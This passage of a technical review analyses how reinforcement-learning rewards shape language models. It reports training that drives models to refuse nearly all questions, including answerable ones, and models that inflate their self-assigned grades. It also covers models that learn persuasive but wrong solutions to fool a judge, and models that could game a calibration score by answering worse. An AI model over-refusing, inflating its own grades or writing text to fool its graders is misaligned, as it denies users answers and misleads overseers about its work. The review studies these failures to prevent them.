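Deng and colleagues left out their penalty for accepting faulty programs, but researchers often propose a similar one to reduce hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state with confidence. As in Bottman and Oblomkov's arithmetic runs, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs λ, and abstaining earns 0. By the break-even formula (b + c)/(r + c), answering is then better than abstaining only if the model's chance of being right, q, satisfies

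q > λ/(1 + λ)

The right-hand side is Chow's threshold. With λ = 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With λ = 4.5, the threshold rises to 4.5/5.5, or about 82%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of scoring because ordinary benchmarks reward guessing by scoring both wrong answers and abstentions 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined do this, and the tenth may still rate an abstention below a partly false answer. The paper proposes stating a confidence target t in each prompt and subtracting t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, which makes t the confidence threshold for answering. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.) Stating the target allows one model to score best at every target, whereas with a hidden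 penalty a cautious model scores best under some penalties and a bolder one under others.

This proposal concerns evaluation, but other researchers use the same scores as a training reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that such training can teach a model to refuse nearly every question, including those it could answer.

### How the reward and the anchor fade together

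Che and colleagues analyse a model that first decides whether to answer and only then writes the answer. They call this decision the gate. The model answers with probability

σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

where v is a number that training can raise or lower. At v = 2 the model answers 88% of the time, at v = 0 half the time, and at v = −8 about once in 3,000 attempts.

Let m be the expected score for answering, q − λ(1 − q), or (1 + λ)q − λ. The average reward on the question is σ(v) · m, and its gradient with respect to v is

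σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) · m

Training therefore raises the probability of answering, σ(v), if answering earns more reward than refusing, and lowers it if answering earns less. The factor σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and close to zero when it almost always answers or almost always refuses. A model that almost always refuses rarely samples an answer, so training provides little evidence about whether answering would earn more reward.

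The KL anchor should limit this drift. With weight β and a starting value v₀, it pulls v back with a force of

σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) · β(v₀ − v)

The distance v₀ − v grows as the gate closes, but the same factor multiplies it and shrinks much faster. For a question that the model gets right 25% of the time, λ = 4.5 gives m = −3.125. The table shows both forces for β = 0.01 and v₀ = 2:

| v | Chance of answering | Push from the reward | Pull from the anchor |
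|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | −0.33 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.78 | 0.005 |
| −4 | 1.8% | −0.055 | 0.0011 |
| −8 | 0.03% | −0.0010 | 0.00003 |

In this range, the anchor's pull is at most about 3% of the reward's push. The two would balance only near v = −310, where the model would effectively never answer.

The anchor also penalizes total refusal only slightly. The KL divergence between a model that always refuses and one that answers 88% of the time is log(1/0.12), or about 2.1. At β = 0.01, the penalty is about 0.02, while refusing avoids an average loss of 0.88 × 3.125 = 2.75.

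The usual KL anchor averages over the trained model's choices, so answers that the model no longer gives hardly affect it. The reverse KL divergence averages over the starting model's choices and grows without limit as answers disappear. Che and colleagues show that using it as the anchor would keep the answer rate at a level proportional to β. In this example that level is only about 0.3%, so it would keep a few answers in the training data without preventing near-total refusal. A bonus for varied output doesn't help either, because its gradient contains the same vanishing factor.

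### How hard questions close the gate on easy ones

Under this rule, the model is right to refuse a question it has a 25% chance of answering correctly. The harm comes from questions sharing parameters. If every question had its own gate, each gate would settle at v₀ + m/β, which is about −310 for the hard question above and 75 for a question the model gets right 95% of the time. The model would therefore refuse the first and answer the second. Only questions very close to the threshold could be wrongly refused or wrongly answered.

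A language model uses the same weights for all questions. Che and colleagues represent this with a gate value made of two parts. One part is common to all questions, and the other depends on an internal signal of how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose that 80% of the training questions are hard (25% accuracy) and 20% are easy (95% accuracy), again with λ = 4.5:

| Policy | Score on hard questions | Score on easy questions | Average |
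|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | −3.125 | 0.725 | −2.355 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers only easy questions | 0 | 0.725 | 0.145 |

As long as the model answers easy and hard questions about equally often, the hard ones push the common part down about 17 times as strongly as the easy ones push it up. The gate therefore closes on the easy questions too. Once it has closed, the vanishing factor weakens the push that could reopen it.

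Within the class of models they analyse, Che and colleagues find that this collapse requires three conditions:

1. Answering every question would lose score on average, which means that the model's mean accuracy is below Chow's threshold.
2. The questions share a gate whose signal has a limited range, so training cannot easily separate easy questions from hard ones.
3. The model chooses to abstain as an action during training.

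In the example, mean accuracy is 39%, far below the required 82%. The limit on the signal matters because an unlimited signal could keep the gate open for the most promising questions no matter how far the common part fell. In the researchers' simulations, a model with an unlimited signal recovered the best policy after about 10,000 units of training time, while a model with a weak, limited signal still refused everything after 10 million.

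The simulated questions had a mean accuracy of 55%. With λ = 1, answering every question raised the score on average, and the model didn't collapse. With λ = 4.5, the model refused every question after 10,000 units of training, even when its signal was strong enough that the best policy would have answered 47% of them.

### Why the reward curve looks healthy

In the example, a model that starts by answering 88% of the questions has an average reward of −2.07. Refusing everything raises the reward to zero, so the reward improves throughout the collapse.

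The shape of the curve follows from the vanishing factor. Let D be the average loss from answering, here 2.355, and let p be the probability of answering once it has become small. The push on v is then about −D · p. Because p is close to e^v, it changes at a rate of about −D · p². The solution is

1/p = 1/p₀ + D · t

where p₀ is the value of p at the start of this phase and t is the training time since then. The average reward is −D · p, which approaches −1/t. The reward therefore rises quickly and then levels off, as it often does in successful training. (The exact result includes logarithmic corrections, because the gate also learns slowly to tell the questions apart.)

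To detect the failure from the reward alone, a developer would have to notice that the reward stays below the 0.145 the model would earn by answering the easy questions, and developers usually don't know that figure. Measuring coverage on a fixed set of questions that the starting model answers reliably would reveal the collapse immediately.

### How GRPO replaces the chosen penalty

The calculation so far assumes a trainer that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO does, and this changes the penalty itself once answers become rare. Suppose that seven of eight rollouts abstain and one answers, earning a reward R. The group's mean is R/8 and its standard deviation is |R| · √7/8, so the answer's advantage is

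(R − R/8) / (|R| · √7/8) = √7 if R is positive, −√7 if R is negative

A right answer gets 2.65, and a wrong one gets −2.65 whether λ is 1, 4.5 or 9. Training therefore behaves as if λ were 1, and the threshold moves to 50%.

For a question with 70% accuracy and λ = 4.5, the chosen rule favours refusal. GRPO also discourages answering while several rollouts in each group answer, but encourages it once answers are rarer than about one per group. Che and colleagues show that, for a question with its own gate, the answer rate settles roughly in proportion to 1/G, where G is the group size. The rate then depends mainly on group size, and the penalty has much less effect.

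With the lower threshold of 50%, the model would still learn to refuse everything on the 80/20 mixture. Mean accuracy there is only 39%, so a rare answer has an average advantage of 2.65 × (0.39 − 0.61) = −0.58. If mean accuracy were 60%, the average advantage would be 0.53, and GRPO would push the model back towards answering before refusal became total.

Eventually most groups contain only refusals. If the model answers one time in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight are all refusals, so their rewards are equal and they contribute no gradient. Some trainers, including a GRPO variant called DAPO, discard such groups and sample new ones. Each update then moves the model about 125 times as far on average but needs about 125 times as many rollouts, so the expected push towards refusal per rollout is unchanged.

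In code repair, groups with varied rewards contain the rare successes that the agent needs. Here, such groups push the model towards refusal on average, so selecting them only concentrates the harmful signal. Selecting them also weakens any KL anchor, which acts once per update and therefore less often per rollout. DAPO removes the anchor entirely. Che and colleagues conclude that repairing the collapse requires a different score or a different way of computing advantages.

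### The collapse in language models

Che and colleagues tested the theory by training all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions, with λ = 4.5. The first token had to be a symbol for either answering or refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering from the model's output. A refusal ended the response. They subtracted a baseline but didn't divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's altered penalty cannot explain the result.

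About 80% of the training questions were hard ones, which the model got right 15–35% of the time, and the rest were easy ones, which it got right at least 90% of the time. The researchers measured how often the model chose to answer 500 separate easy questions. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept their KL penalty. They also ran both versions once with a 7-billion-parameter model.

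| Run | Median chance of answering at the start | After 10 steps | After 8,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, penalty (three runs) | 1.000 | 0.004–0.008 | Below 0.00002 |
| 1.5B, control (three runs) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 7B, penalty (one run) | 0.555 | Near zero | 1.000 |
| 7B, control (one run) | 0.555 | 0.930 | 1.000 |

When forced to answer, the 1.5B model was still right 94–97% of the time. The researchers sampled 256 forced answers per question. For at least 432 of the 500 questions in each run, they could show with 95% confidence that accuracy stayed above Chow's threshold at every check.

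The control is the strongest evidence about the cause, because removing the reward for hard questions kept the gate open on the easy ones in all three pairs of runs. At the end of the penalty runs, the reward gradient on a fixed test batch was zero, compared with 108 at the same point in the control, and the anchor's gradient was less than a billionth. The average reward rose early in two of the three penalty runs, as the theory predicts. The third collapsed before the measurement period ended.

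Automatic grading marked some correct answers wrong because their wording differed from the reference, which made the hard questions look somewhat harder than they were. After checking 3,600 graded answers by hand, the researchers put accuracy on hard questions at 30–35% instead of 23%. That raises the mixture's mean accuracy to about 46%, still far below 82%.

The 7B model was more cautious from the start. Given the option to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer, compared with 91% without the option. It still stopped answering within ten steps, and its median chance of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It began to answer again between steps 6,310 and 7,943. By the end, the median was back at 1.000 but the mean was only 0.65, so the model probably still refused a substantial minority of the easy questions.

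The theory allows for such an escape. The gate slowly learns to separate easy questions from hard ones even while it is nearly closed, and eventually the easy ones can dominate the small remaining gradient. In the simulations, the time this took varied by more than five orders of magnitude across a narrow range of penalties, so one 7B run shows that recovery is possible but gives no useful estimate of when to expect it. A developer who stopped that run after 5,000 steps would have kept a model that refused almost everything.

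### Training runs that did not collapse

The same kind of reward has also worked well. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used GRPO with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested the models with and without retrieved documents. The figures are percentages of CRAG questions:

| Model and setting | Right before | Wrong before | Right after | Wrong after | Abstained after |
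|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, documents | 48.8 | 43.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no documents | 40.1 | 44.5 | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, documents | 49.0 | 38.4 | 50.4 | 17.3 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 30.6 | 48.1 | 24.9 | 8.7 | 66.4 |

When given documents, both models gave far fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. The abstentions were also selective. Llama abstained on 84.5% of a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly. When Wei and colleagues gave abstentions and wrong answers the same reward of −1, Llama's accuracy with documents rose to 60.3%, but it almost never abstained and answered 39.5% of questions wrongly.

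Under TruthRL's reward, the other rollouts in a group decide whether an abstention gains or loses. Suppose two of eight rollouts abstain:

| Other six rollouts | Advantage of a right answer | Of an abstention | Of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 right, 1 wrong | 0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| 1 right, 5 wrong | 2.12 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

A group penalizes abstention only if its right answers outnumber its wrong ones, which is Chow's threshold at λ = 1. Wei and colleagues describe groups with at least one right answer as penalizing abstention, but the second row is a counterexample.

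Che and colleagues see no contradiction with their theory. At λ = 1, GRPO's effective penalty equals the chosen penalty. Retrieved documents or carefully selected questions may also raise mean accuracy above 50%, so that answering every question no longer loses points on average. The TruthRL figures are consistent with this for Llama with retrieved documents, which was right on 53% of the questions it attempted before training.

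That explanation fits other results less well. Without documents, Qwen was right on only 39% of its attempts before training, yet the trained model still answered a third of the questions and got 74% of those right. If the training questions were about as hard for it, the model didn't collapse even though the first condition for collapse was met.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, using a Llama model that was given documents. If the reward for abstaining is *a*, answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *a*)/2.

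| Reward for abstaining | Accuracy needed | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

In the last row, answering everything would have scored worse than refusing everything, since even the model trained only for accuracy was right 60.3% of the time. The model in that row still abstained on only a third of the questions. GRPO's change to the penalty may be part of the reason. Once answers are rare, the effective threshold falls to 50%, and training pushes a model that is right more often than that back towards answering. TruthRL's models also wrote their refusals in ordinary language, often after reading documents, which may let them tell hard questions from easy ones better than a limited signal would. Neither study tested these explanations.

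One TruthRL run did end in refusal. After Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a rule-based checker, the trained model answered 3.6% of the questions wrongly and almost none correctly, and abstained on about 96%. They attribute this to the checker's coarse feedback. More specifically, the checker may have rejected correct answers for their wording, pushing the measured success rate below Chow's threshold. If it accepted only two thirds of Llama's correct answers, for example, the measured success rate on attempted questions would fall from 53% to 35%, and answering would reduce the score on average.

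*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to make abstention depend more on each question's difficulty. It keeps TruthRL's rewards but adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of every abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. An abstention's advantage rises from 0.71 to 1.37 when the group has one right and five wrong answers, and falls from −0.71 to −1.37 when it has five right and one wrong. If every rollout abstains, p̂ is undefined and the method makes no adjustment, so it cannot correct a model that already refuses everything.

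Their evidence is weak. They trained on 656 questions for 20 steps and ran each setting once. The adjustment improved the main measure of abstention on only 17 of 31 test sets. Performance collapsed when they scaled the adjustment by 0.3 but not by 0.5 or 1, which suggests that results vary considerably from run to run. In Che and colleagues' study, the collapse took only ten steps, but the two studies used different training set-ups, so the step counts are not comparable.

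A penalty of 1 is not safe for every model and set of questions. Che and colleagues point to AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge benchmark that scores answers the same way as TruthRL. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. If these models abstain whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level, training on such questions would at first push at least 33 of them towards refusal. That assumption is untested, and newer models may score higher.

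The experiments with collapse are narrow too. Che and colleagues used one family of models and built the training mixtures to meet their first condition. Their proofs leave out the clipping that GRPO uses and don't cover an ordinary language model that uses the same weights to write both answers and refusals, although their experiments did use such models. They didn't test free-form refusals. The results show that an error penalty can make a capable model refuse everything, but not how often this happens in normal training.

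### Keeping warranted abstention

A developer can prevent the collapse by making it profitable, on average, to answer everything. This requires a penalty below q̄/(1 − q̄), where q̄ is the model's mean accuracy on the training questions. For the 80/20 mixture the limit is 0.39/0.61, or 0.64. The hard questions would still favour abstention, but the model would also learn to answer whenever it was more than 39% confident, which may be too bold for medical or legal questions. (As in Bottman and Oblomkov's arithmetic runs, improving accuracy can raise this limit during training.)

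The other way to meet this requirement is to keep λ at 4.5 and remove hard questions until they make up no more than about 19% of the mixture. Removing all of them would also remove the examples from which the model could learn to abstain.

A different anchor may help if the model already has a good sense of what it knows. In Che and colleagues' simulations, penalizing changes to the weights instead of changes to the output probabilities brought coverage back to nearly that of the best policy when the model's signal about what it knew was medium or strong. With a weak signal, the model still refused everything, although the best policy would have answered 3.5% of the questions.

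Removing abstention from the trained actions removes the gate. Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and applying Chow's threshold only when people use the model. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, leave the language model unchanged and train a small separate network to predict, from its hidden states, whether the answer in progress will be correct. The system stops writing when the predicted chance falls below a chosen level. On a set of olympiad problems, the model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When the system withheld 90% of the answers, 64% of the rest were right, compared with 34% for the other abstention methods they tested. A developer can change the threshold without retraining the language model, so different uses can have different levels of caution.

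## Models that inflate their grades when the grade is the reward

A penalty for wrong answers only works if there is a way to identify them. No program can do this reliably for a summary or a short story, and human graders are slow and expensive. A developer could instead let the model grade its own output and use the grade as the reward. *RLSR* (2025) argues that this can work because checking a solution is often easier than finding one, though it lists reward hacking as an open problem.

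Self-grading also creates a new no-op, because the model can give itself full marks whatever it has written. The slide agent got a small, certain reward for its reviews, but a model that gives itself full marks gets the largest possible reward.

### When full marks beat honest work

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) studied whether models inflate their grades when the grade is the reward. Wireheading means tampering with how a reward is measured instead of doing the task the reward is meant to encourage.

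In their analysis, rewards lie between 0 and 1. Full marks earn 1 at every step, while honest work earns at most r_task on average. With a discount factor γ, taking full marks forever is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

Doing one step of honest work and then taking full marks at every later step is worth at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). Inflating the grade from the start is worth at least 1 − r_task more, so it earns more reward whenever r_task is below 1, for any discount factor γ. In the break-even formula, b is 1, the highest possible reward, so no success rate makes honest work the better choice.

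This comparison of inflated and honest grades doesn't imply that the model will stop doing the task, because a good summary with full marks also earns 1. But the reward doesn't favour a good summary over a bad one with the same grade. Early in training, the summaries may still improve if the model tends to give better ones higher grades. Once every grade is 1, the reward equals the baseline, so the advantage is zero and the summaries stop improving.

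### The three-condition experiment

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. Each task had three conditions:

1. Control: the external score is the reward, and the model gives no grade.
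2. Honest: the model grades its answer, but the external score is still the reward.
3. Selfgrade: the model grades its answer, and the grade is the reward.

The model received the same grading prompt in the second and third conditions, so any difference between them comes from paying for the grade.

On summaries, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under Control, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The next table shows grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy:

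| Task | Selfgrade | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | About 0.92 | About 0.55 |
| Film reviews | About 0.20 | Near zero or negative |
| Arithmetic | Positive, at most 0.25 for Mistral | Near zero or negative |

The limit of 0.25 follows from Mistral's arithmetic accuracy of 0.75, since no grade can exceed 1.

Africa and Ting suggest that honest work on an ambiguous task earns models less reward, which makes giving themselves full marks more attractive early in training. But the same limit on inflation may explain much of the difference. If the grades for film reviews were also close to 1, inflation of 0.20 would mean that accuracy was about 0.80. The models might have inflated their grades as much as they could on both tasks.

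In the Honest condition, where grades did not affect the reward, grades for summaries were already 0.55 too high, so rewarding the grades added about 0.37. For film reviews, it added at least 0.20. The two effects are therefore closer than they appear from the raw figures. ROUGE may also account for some of the apparent overconfidence, because it can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference.

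Under Selfgrade, Llama mostly abandoned the tasks, but Mistral still did arithmetic fairly well while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that add together. But the reward contained only the grade, so a right answer could increase the reward only if the model graded right answers higher. Mistral may have kept an ability it already had, or improved before its grades reached the maximum.

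Basing the reward on the external score removed most of the inflation. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might still inflate grades that don't affect its reward, to influence whether people deploy it, but they didn't test this. Training also gives the model no incentive to make those grades accurate unless the grades are scored against known outcomes.

### A frozen copy as the judge

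Selfgrade rewarded the model directly for writing a high grade. In reinforcement learning contemplation, the grade comes from a frozen copy of the starting model, so training can't change the grader. Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, asked the copy whether each answer was correct and gave a reward of 1 for yes and 0 for no. For summaries, the copy gave a score from 1 to 10. They also used a KL anchor and a bonus for varied output.

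They tested a 780-million-parameter model on twelve reasoning tasks and compared the frozen judge with training on the true answers:

| Task | Before training | Frozen judge | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 31.2% | 37.1% | 43.9% |
| Ordering seven objects | 35.2% | 39.2% | 45.7% |
| Who is lying (yes or no) | 43.6% | 52.9% | 72.2% |
| Plausible sports sentences (yes or no) | 53.2% | 53.5% | 68.8% |
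| Following directions (yes or no) | 46.4% | 57.1% | 55.6% |

On average, the frozen judge produced a little under half the gain that true answers did. It did worst on two of the yes-or-no tasks, where accuracy ended near the 50% expected from guessing. This makes sense because deciding whether "yes" is the correct answer is the same problem as answering the question. The judge did well on following directions, but the model learned little there even from the true answers.

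Freezing the judge prevents it from becoming more lenient but also preserves its mistakes. If it accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, training makes such answers more common.

### Comparisons among the model's own answers

A model cannot give every answer full marks if it has to choose winners. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced self-examining reinforcement learning, in which the model writes four answers and compares every pair four times. Each answer's reward is its share of wins. Apart from an adjustment for length, every comparison adds one win and one loss, so the model cannot raise all four rewards together.

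Training also rewards the judging. Each verdict gets a reward of 1 if it agrees with the overall ranking of the four answers and −1 if it disagrees. The average reward rose from 0.45 to 0.6 over training, which means about 80% of verdicts agreed with the ranking. This reward measures consistency rather than accuracy. If a judge always preferred flowery prose, its verdicts would be perfectly consistent, and the model would get higher rewards for writing that way.

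Ou and colleagues countered two such biases. They swapped the order of the answers in half the comparisons, counted only pairs of similar length, and gave shorter winners more credit. Without the swaps, the judge came to favour whichever answer appeared second. Without the length rule, summaries grew from about 600 tokens to more than 1,000 within a few iterations. The researchers would have had no such check on a bias they hadn't anticipated.

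The method raised Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, from 52.4% to 59.9%. Without the reward for consistent judging, the win rate reached only 54.5%. The trained model also beat the original in 62.8% of summary comparisons and 61.5% of story comparisons, counting ties as half. Other language models judged these tests and may share some of the trained model's preferences. The improvement came within about 48 training steps, too few to show whether it would last.

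In the same study, Ou and colleagues trained a model with a version of ROUGE as its reward. Its summaries lost to those from self-examination in 295 of 300 comparisons and tied in the other five. A low ROUGE score is therefore weak evidence that a summary, such as one of Africa and Ting's, is bad, and an external score isn't necessarily a better reward than a model's own judgment.

With forced choices, the judge also cannot indicate that nothing needs to change. If all four answers are equally good, their win rates still differ by chance or because of irrelevant details, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences. A yes-or-no judge would accept all four, so there would be no update.

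### Confidence and agreement as the reward

A model's token probabilities offer another way to rank its answers without asking it for a grade. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) had a frozen model write ten solutions to each question. They ranked the solutions by confidence, measured as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, averaged over the final answer. They then trained a reward model on these rankings and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

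In the next table, calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. All figures are percentages.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiArith | 79.4 | 78.1 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 53.7 | 58.6 | 42.9 | 41.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1 | 98.8 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
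| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6 | 88.1 | 12.2 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 2, ARC Easy | 97.0 | 97.0 | 16.1 | 5.1 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5 | 61.1 | 25.1 | 19.6 |

The paper claims better calibration on every task without any loss of accuracy, but Gemma's calibration became slightly worse on both arithmetic tests, Qwen lost accuracy on MultiArith, and the gains elsewhere were uneven.

This method can reinforce confident mistakes. If the model gives a wrong answer with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 for the top two tokens, its confidence is 0.97. A right answer with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 scores 0.3, so the wrong answer ranks higher. The same effect can strengthen a model's habit of refusing. When van Niekerk and colleagues trained Gemma on XSTest, a set of safety prompts, GPT-4o preferred the new responses 63% of the time, but the researchers acknowledge that training also made the model's excessive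 caution worse.

A related method rewards each answer for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that this will help as long as the majority is right more often than a single answer. But *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1 even when that answer is wrong. If a model initially gives the same wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, training can therefore stop it from ever giving the right answer.

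Rollouts also agree most easily on an answer that ignores the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that, by training step 846, answered 0 to science questions regardless of their content. On a question about dissolving sugar, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams but still gave 0 as its final answer. Because all the rollouts agreed, they all received full reward, and under GRPO such a group would provide no gradient that could correct this behavior.

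*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that three self-rewarding methods collapsed on two mathematics datasets. Its own method, which also uses rephrased versions of the questions, trained more steadily. The extra questions alone do not explain this, because majority voting on both the original and rephrased questions did worse.

### What longer training does

The clearest evidence on longer training comes from Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The current model also judged each solution, and the reward was the log probability that it would answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?"

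Unlike in Selfgrade, training did not update the model on the verdict, so the model could raise the reward only by changing the solution. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% across six runs, almost as high as with training on the true answers.

When Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that its judge marked as correct. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer and included phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

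Freezing the judge does not necessarily prevent this. In shorter runs, a frozen copy of Qwen worked about as well as the live model, but with two other frozen judges, accuracy peaked and then began to fall. Averaging the verdicts of the live model and three frozen ones smoothed the reward but did not prevent the collapse. Some persuasive patterns evidently worked on most of the judges.

Separate judges have similar weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately biased a judge towards self-praise. On both datasets, the biased reward kept rising while an unbiased score fell or levelled off.

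Rentschler and Roberts prevented the collapse by giving the judge the correct answers to some problems. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had answers to 1%. The model writing the solutions was not given these answers.

An illustrative calculation suggests why so few can be enough. Suppose that persuasive but wrong solutions raise the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 when the judge lacks the answer. When it has the answer, a wrong solution gets 0.001 and a right one gets 0.99. The average change in reward from switching to persuasion is then:

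| Problems with known answers | Gain on the others | Loss on known answers | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.095 | 0 | +0.095 |
| 1% | 0.094 | 0.069 | +0.025 |
| 10% | 0.086 | 0.690 | −0.604 |

The logarithm matters because it heavily penalizes near-certain rejection. If the reward were the probability itself, known answers on 1% of problems would lower a persuasive model's reward by only 0.01, far less than the 0.089 it gains on the rest.

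*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that researchers have not settled when training without labels works. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that such training succeeds early and then collapses, and reports that using small datasets can prevent the collapse.

### When judging is easier than producing

Self-evaluation has improved models in several of these studies, so a model's own judgment can be a useful reward. Suppose a judge accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. Right answers then earn t on average and wrong ones earn f, so training favours right answers as long as t is greater than f, even if the judge isn't very accurate.

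Pang and colleagues argue that judging is easier than writing, using a task in which a model must write a sentence containing a given set of words. They compared the share of good sentences with the share of correct verdicts on them. The last column below adds the score for giving every sentence the same verdict, whichever verdict is right more often:

| Model size | Good sentences | Correct verdicts | Same verdict every time |
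|---|---|---|---|
| 780 million | 27% | 42% | 73% |
| 3 billion | 39% | 54% | 61% |
| 11 billion | 60% | 66% | 60% |

The two smaller models would have judged more accurately by rejecting every sentence. Their verdicts could still have been useful, since the smallest model would score 42% if it accepted every good sentence and rejected about a fifth of the bad ones. But comparing writing accuracy with judging accuracy doesn't show that the verdicts were useful. The difference between t and f would be a better test.

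Judging is probably easier when a task has requirements the model can check one by one, such as whether a sentence contains four given words. It offers little advantage on yes-or-no questions or when the model lacks a fact that both the answer and the verdict depend on. Before SCoRe training, Gemini's revisions made its mathematics answers worse, which suggests it often couldn't tell which ones were wrong.

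The value of f also changes during training, because it depends on which wrong answers the model writes. A judge may reject most of the model's early mistakes but accept nearly all solutions with a persuasive ending. As training makes those solutions more common, f rises until right answers no longer earn more reward than wrong ones. This would explain how a judge can improve a model at first and later ruin it.

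The successful studies all limited this process, but not always with an outside check. Pang and colleagues kept the judge fixed and anchored the model to its starting point. Ou and colleagues wrote rules against two known biases and trained briefly. Van Niekerk and colleagues took their rankings from a frozen model. None of the three used correct answers in the reward, although the researchers measured the results with outside tests.

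Other designs include an outside check in the reward. *JURY-RL* (2026) selects a candidate by a vote among the model's answers, then uses a proof to decide whether the candidate is right. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how an environment will respond to an agent. Such a model can learn to raise its judge's score by inserting self-praise, so part of the reward comes from fixed rules that praise cannot influence.

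For a task with some known answers, a developer could use a few in the reward and keep others to check accuracy during training. Summaries and stories have no answer key, so people would have to grade a sample instead. Rentschler and Roberts showed that known answers prevented collapse in mathematics, but they did not test whether a small number of human grades would prevent it in writing.

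## Training a model to predict whether its own answer is correct

If a developer rewards a model for grading its own answers highly, it learns to give high grades. The developer can instead reward accurate grades by asking the model how likely its answer is to be right and comparing that estimate with the outcome. This requires an answer key or some other check during training, but the trained model can then report its confidence on questions without one.

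Let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the probability of being right that the model reports. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is

1 − (Y − c)²

If the model reports 90% confidence, it scores 0.99 when its answer is right and 0.19 when it is wrong. If it reports 100% and is wrong, it scores 0, so it can no longer earn the maximum by inflating every grade.

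If the answer has a true chance q of being right, the average score is

q·[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − q)·[1 − c²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (c − q)²

Only the last term depends on the reported confidence c, and it is zero when c = q. For an answer that is 70% likely to be right, reporting 70% scores 0.79 on average, reporting 50% scores 0.75, and reporting 100% scores 0.70.

A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability always gives the best average score. Some plausible rules are not proper, such as 1 − |Y − c|, where c is the reported probability that the answer is correct and Y is 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, reporting 70% earns an average score of 0.58, while reporting 100% earns 0.70. Under this rule, the model gets the best average score by claiming certainty whenever its answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

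### Why a calibrated report is not enough

The model produces both the answer and the confidence report, so it can sometimes raise its Brier score by answering worse. If it is right with probability q and reports q honestly, its average score is 1 − q(1 − q), which is lowest when it is right half the time. A model that is right 30% of the time scores 0.79. If its accuracy falls to 10% and it reports this, it scores 0.91. A blank answer with a confidence of zero scores 1, the maximum, and is much easier to learn than the correct answer to a hard question.

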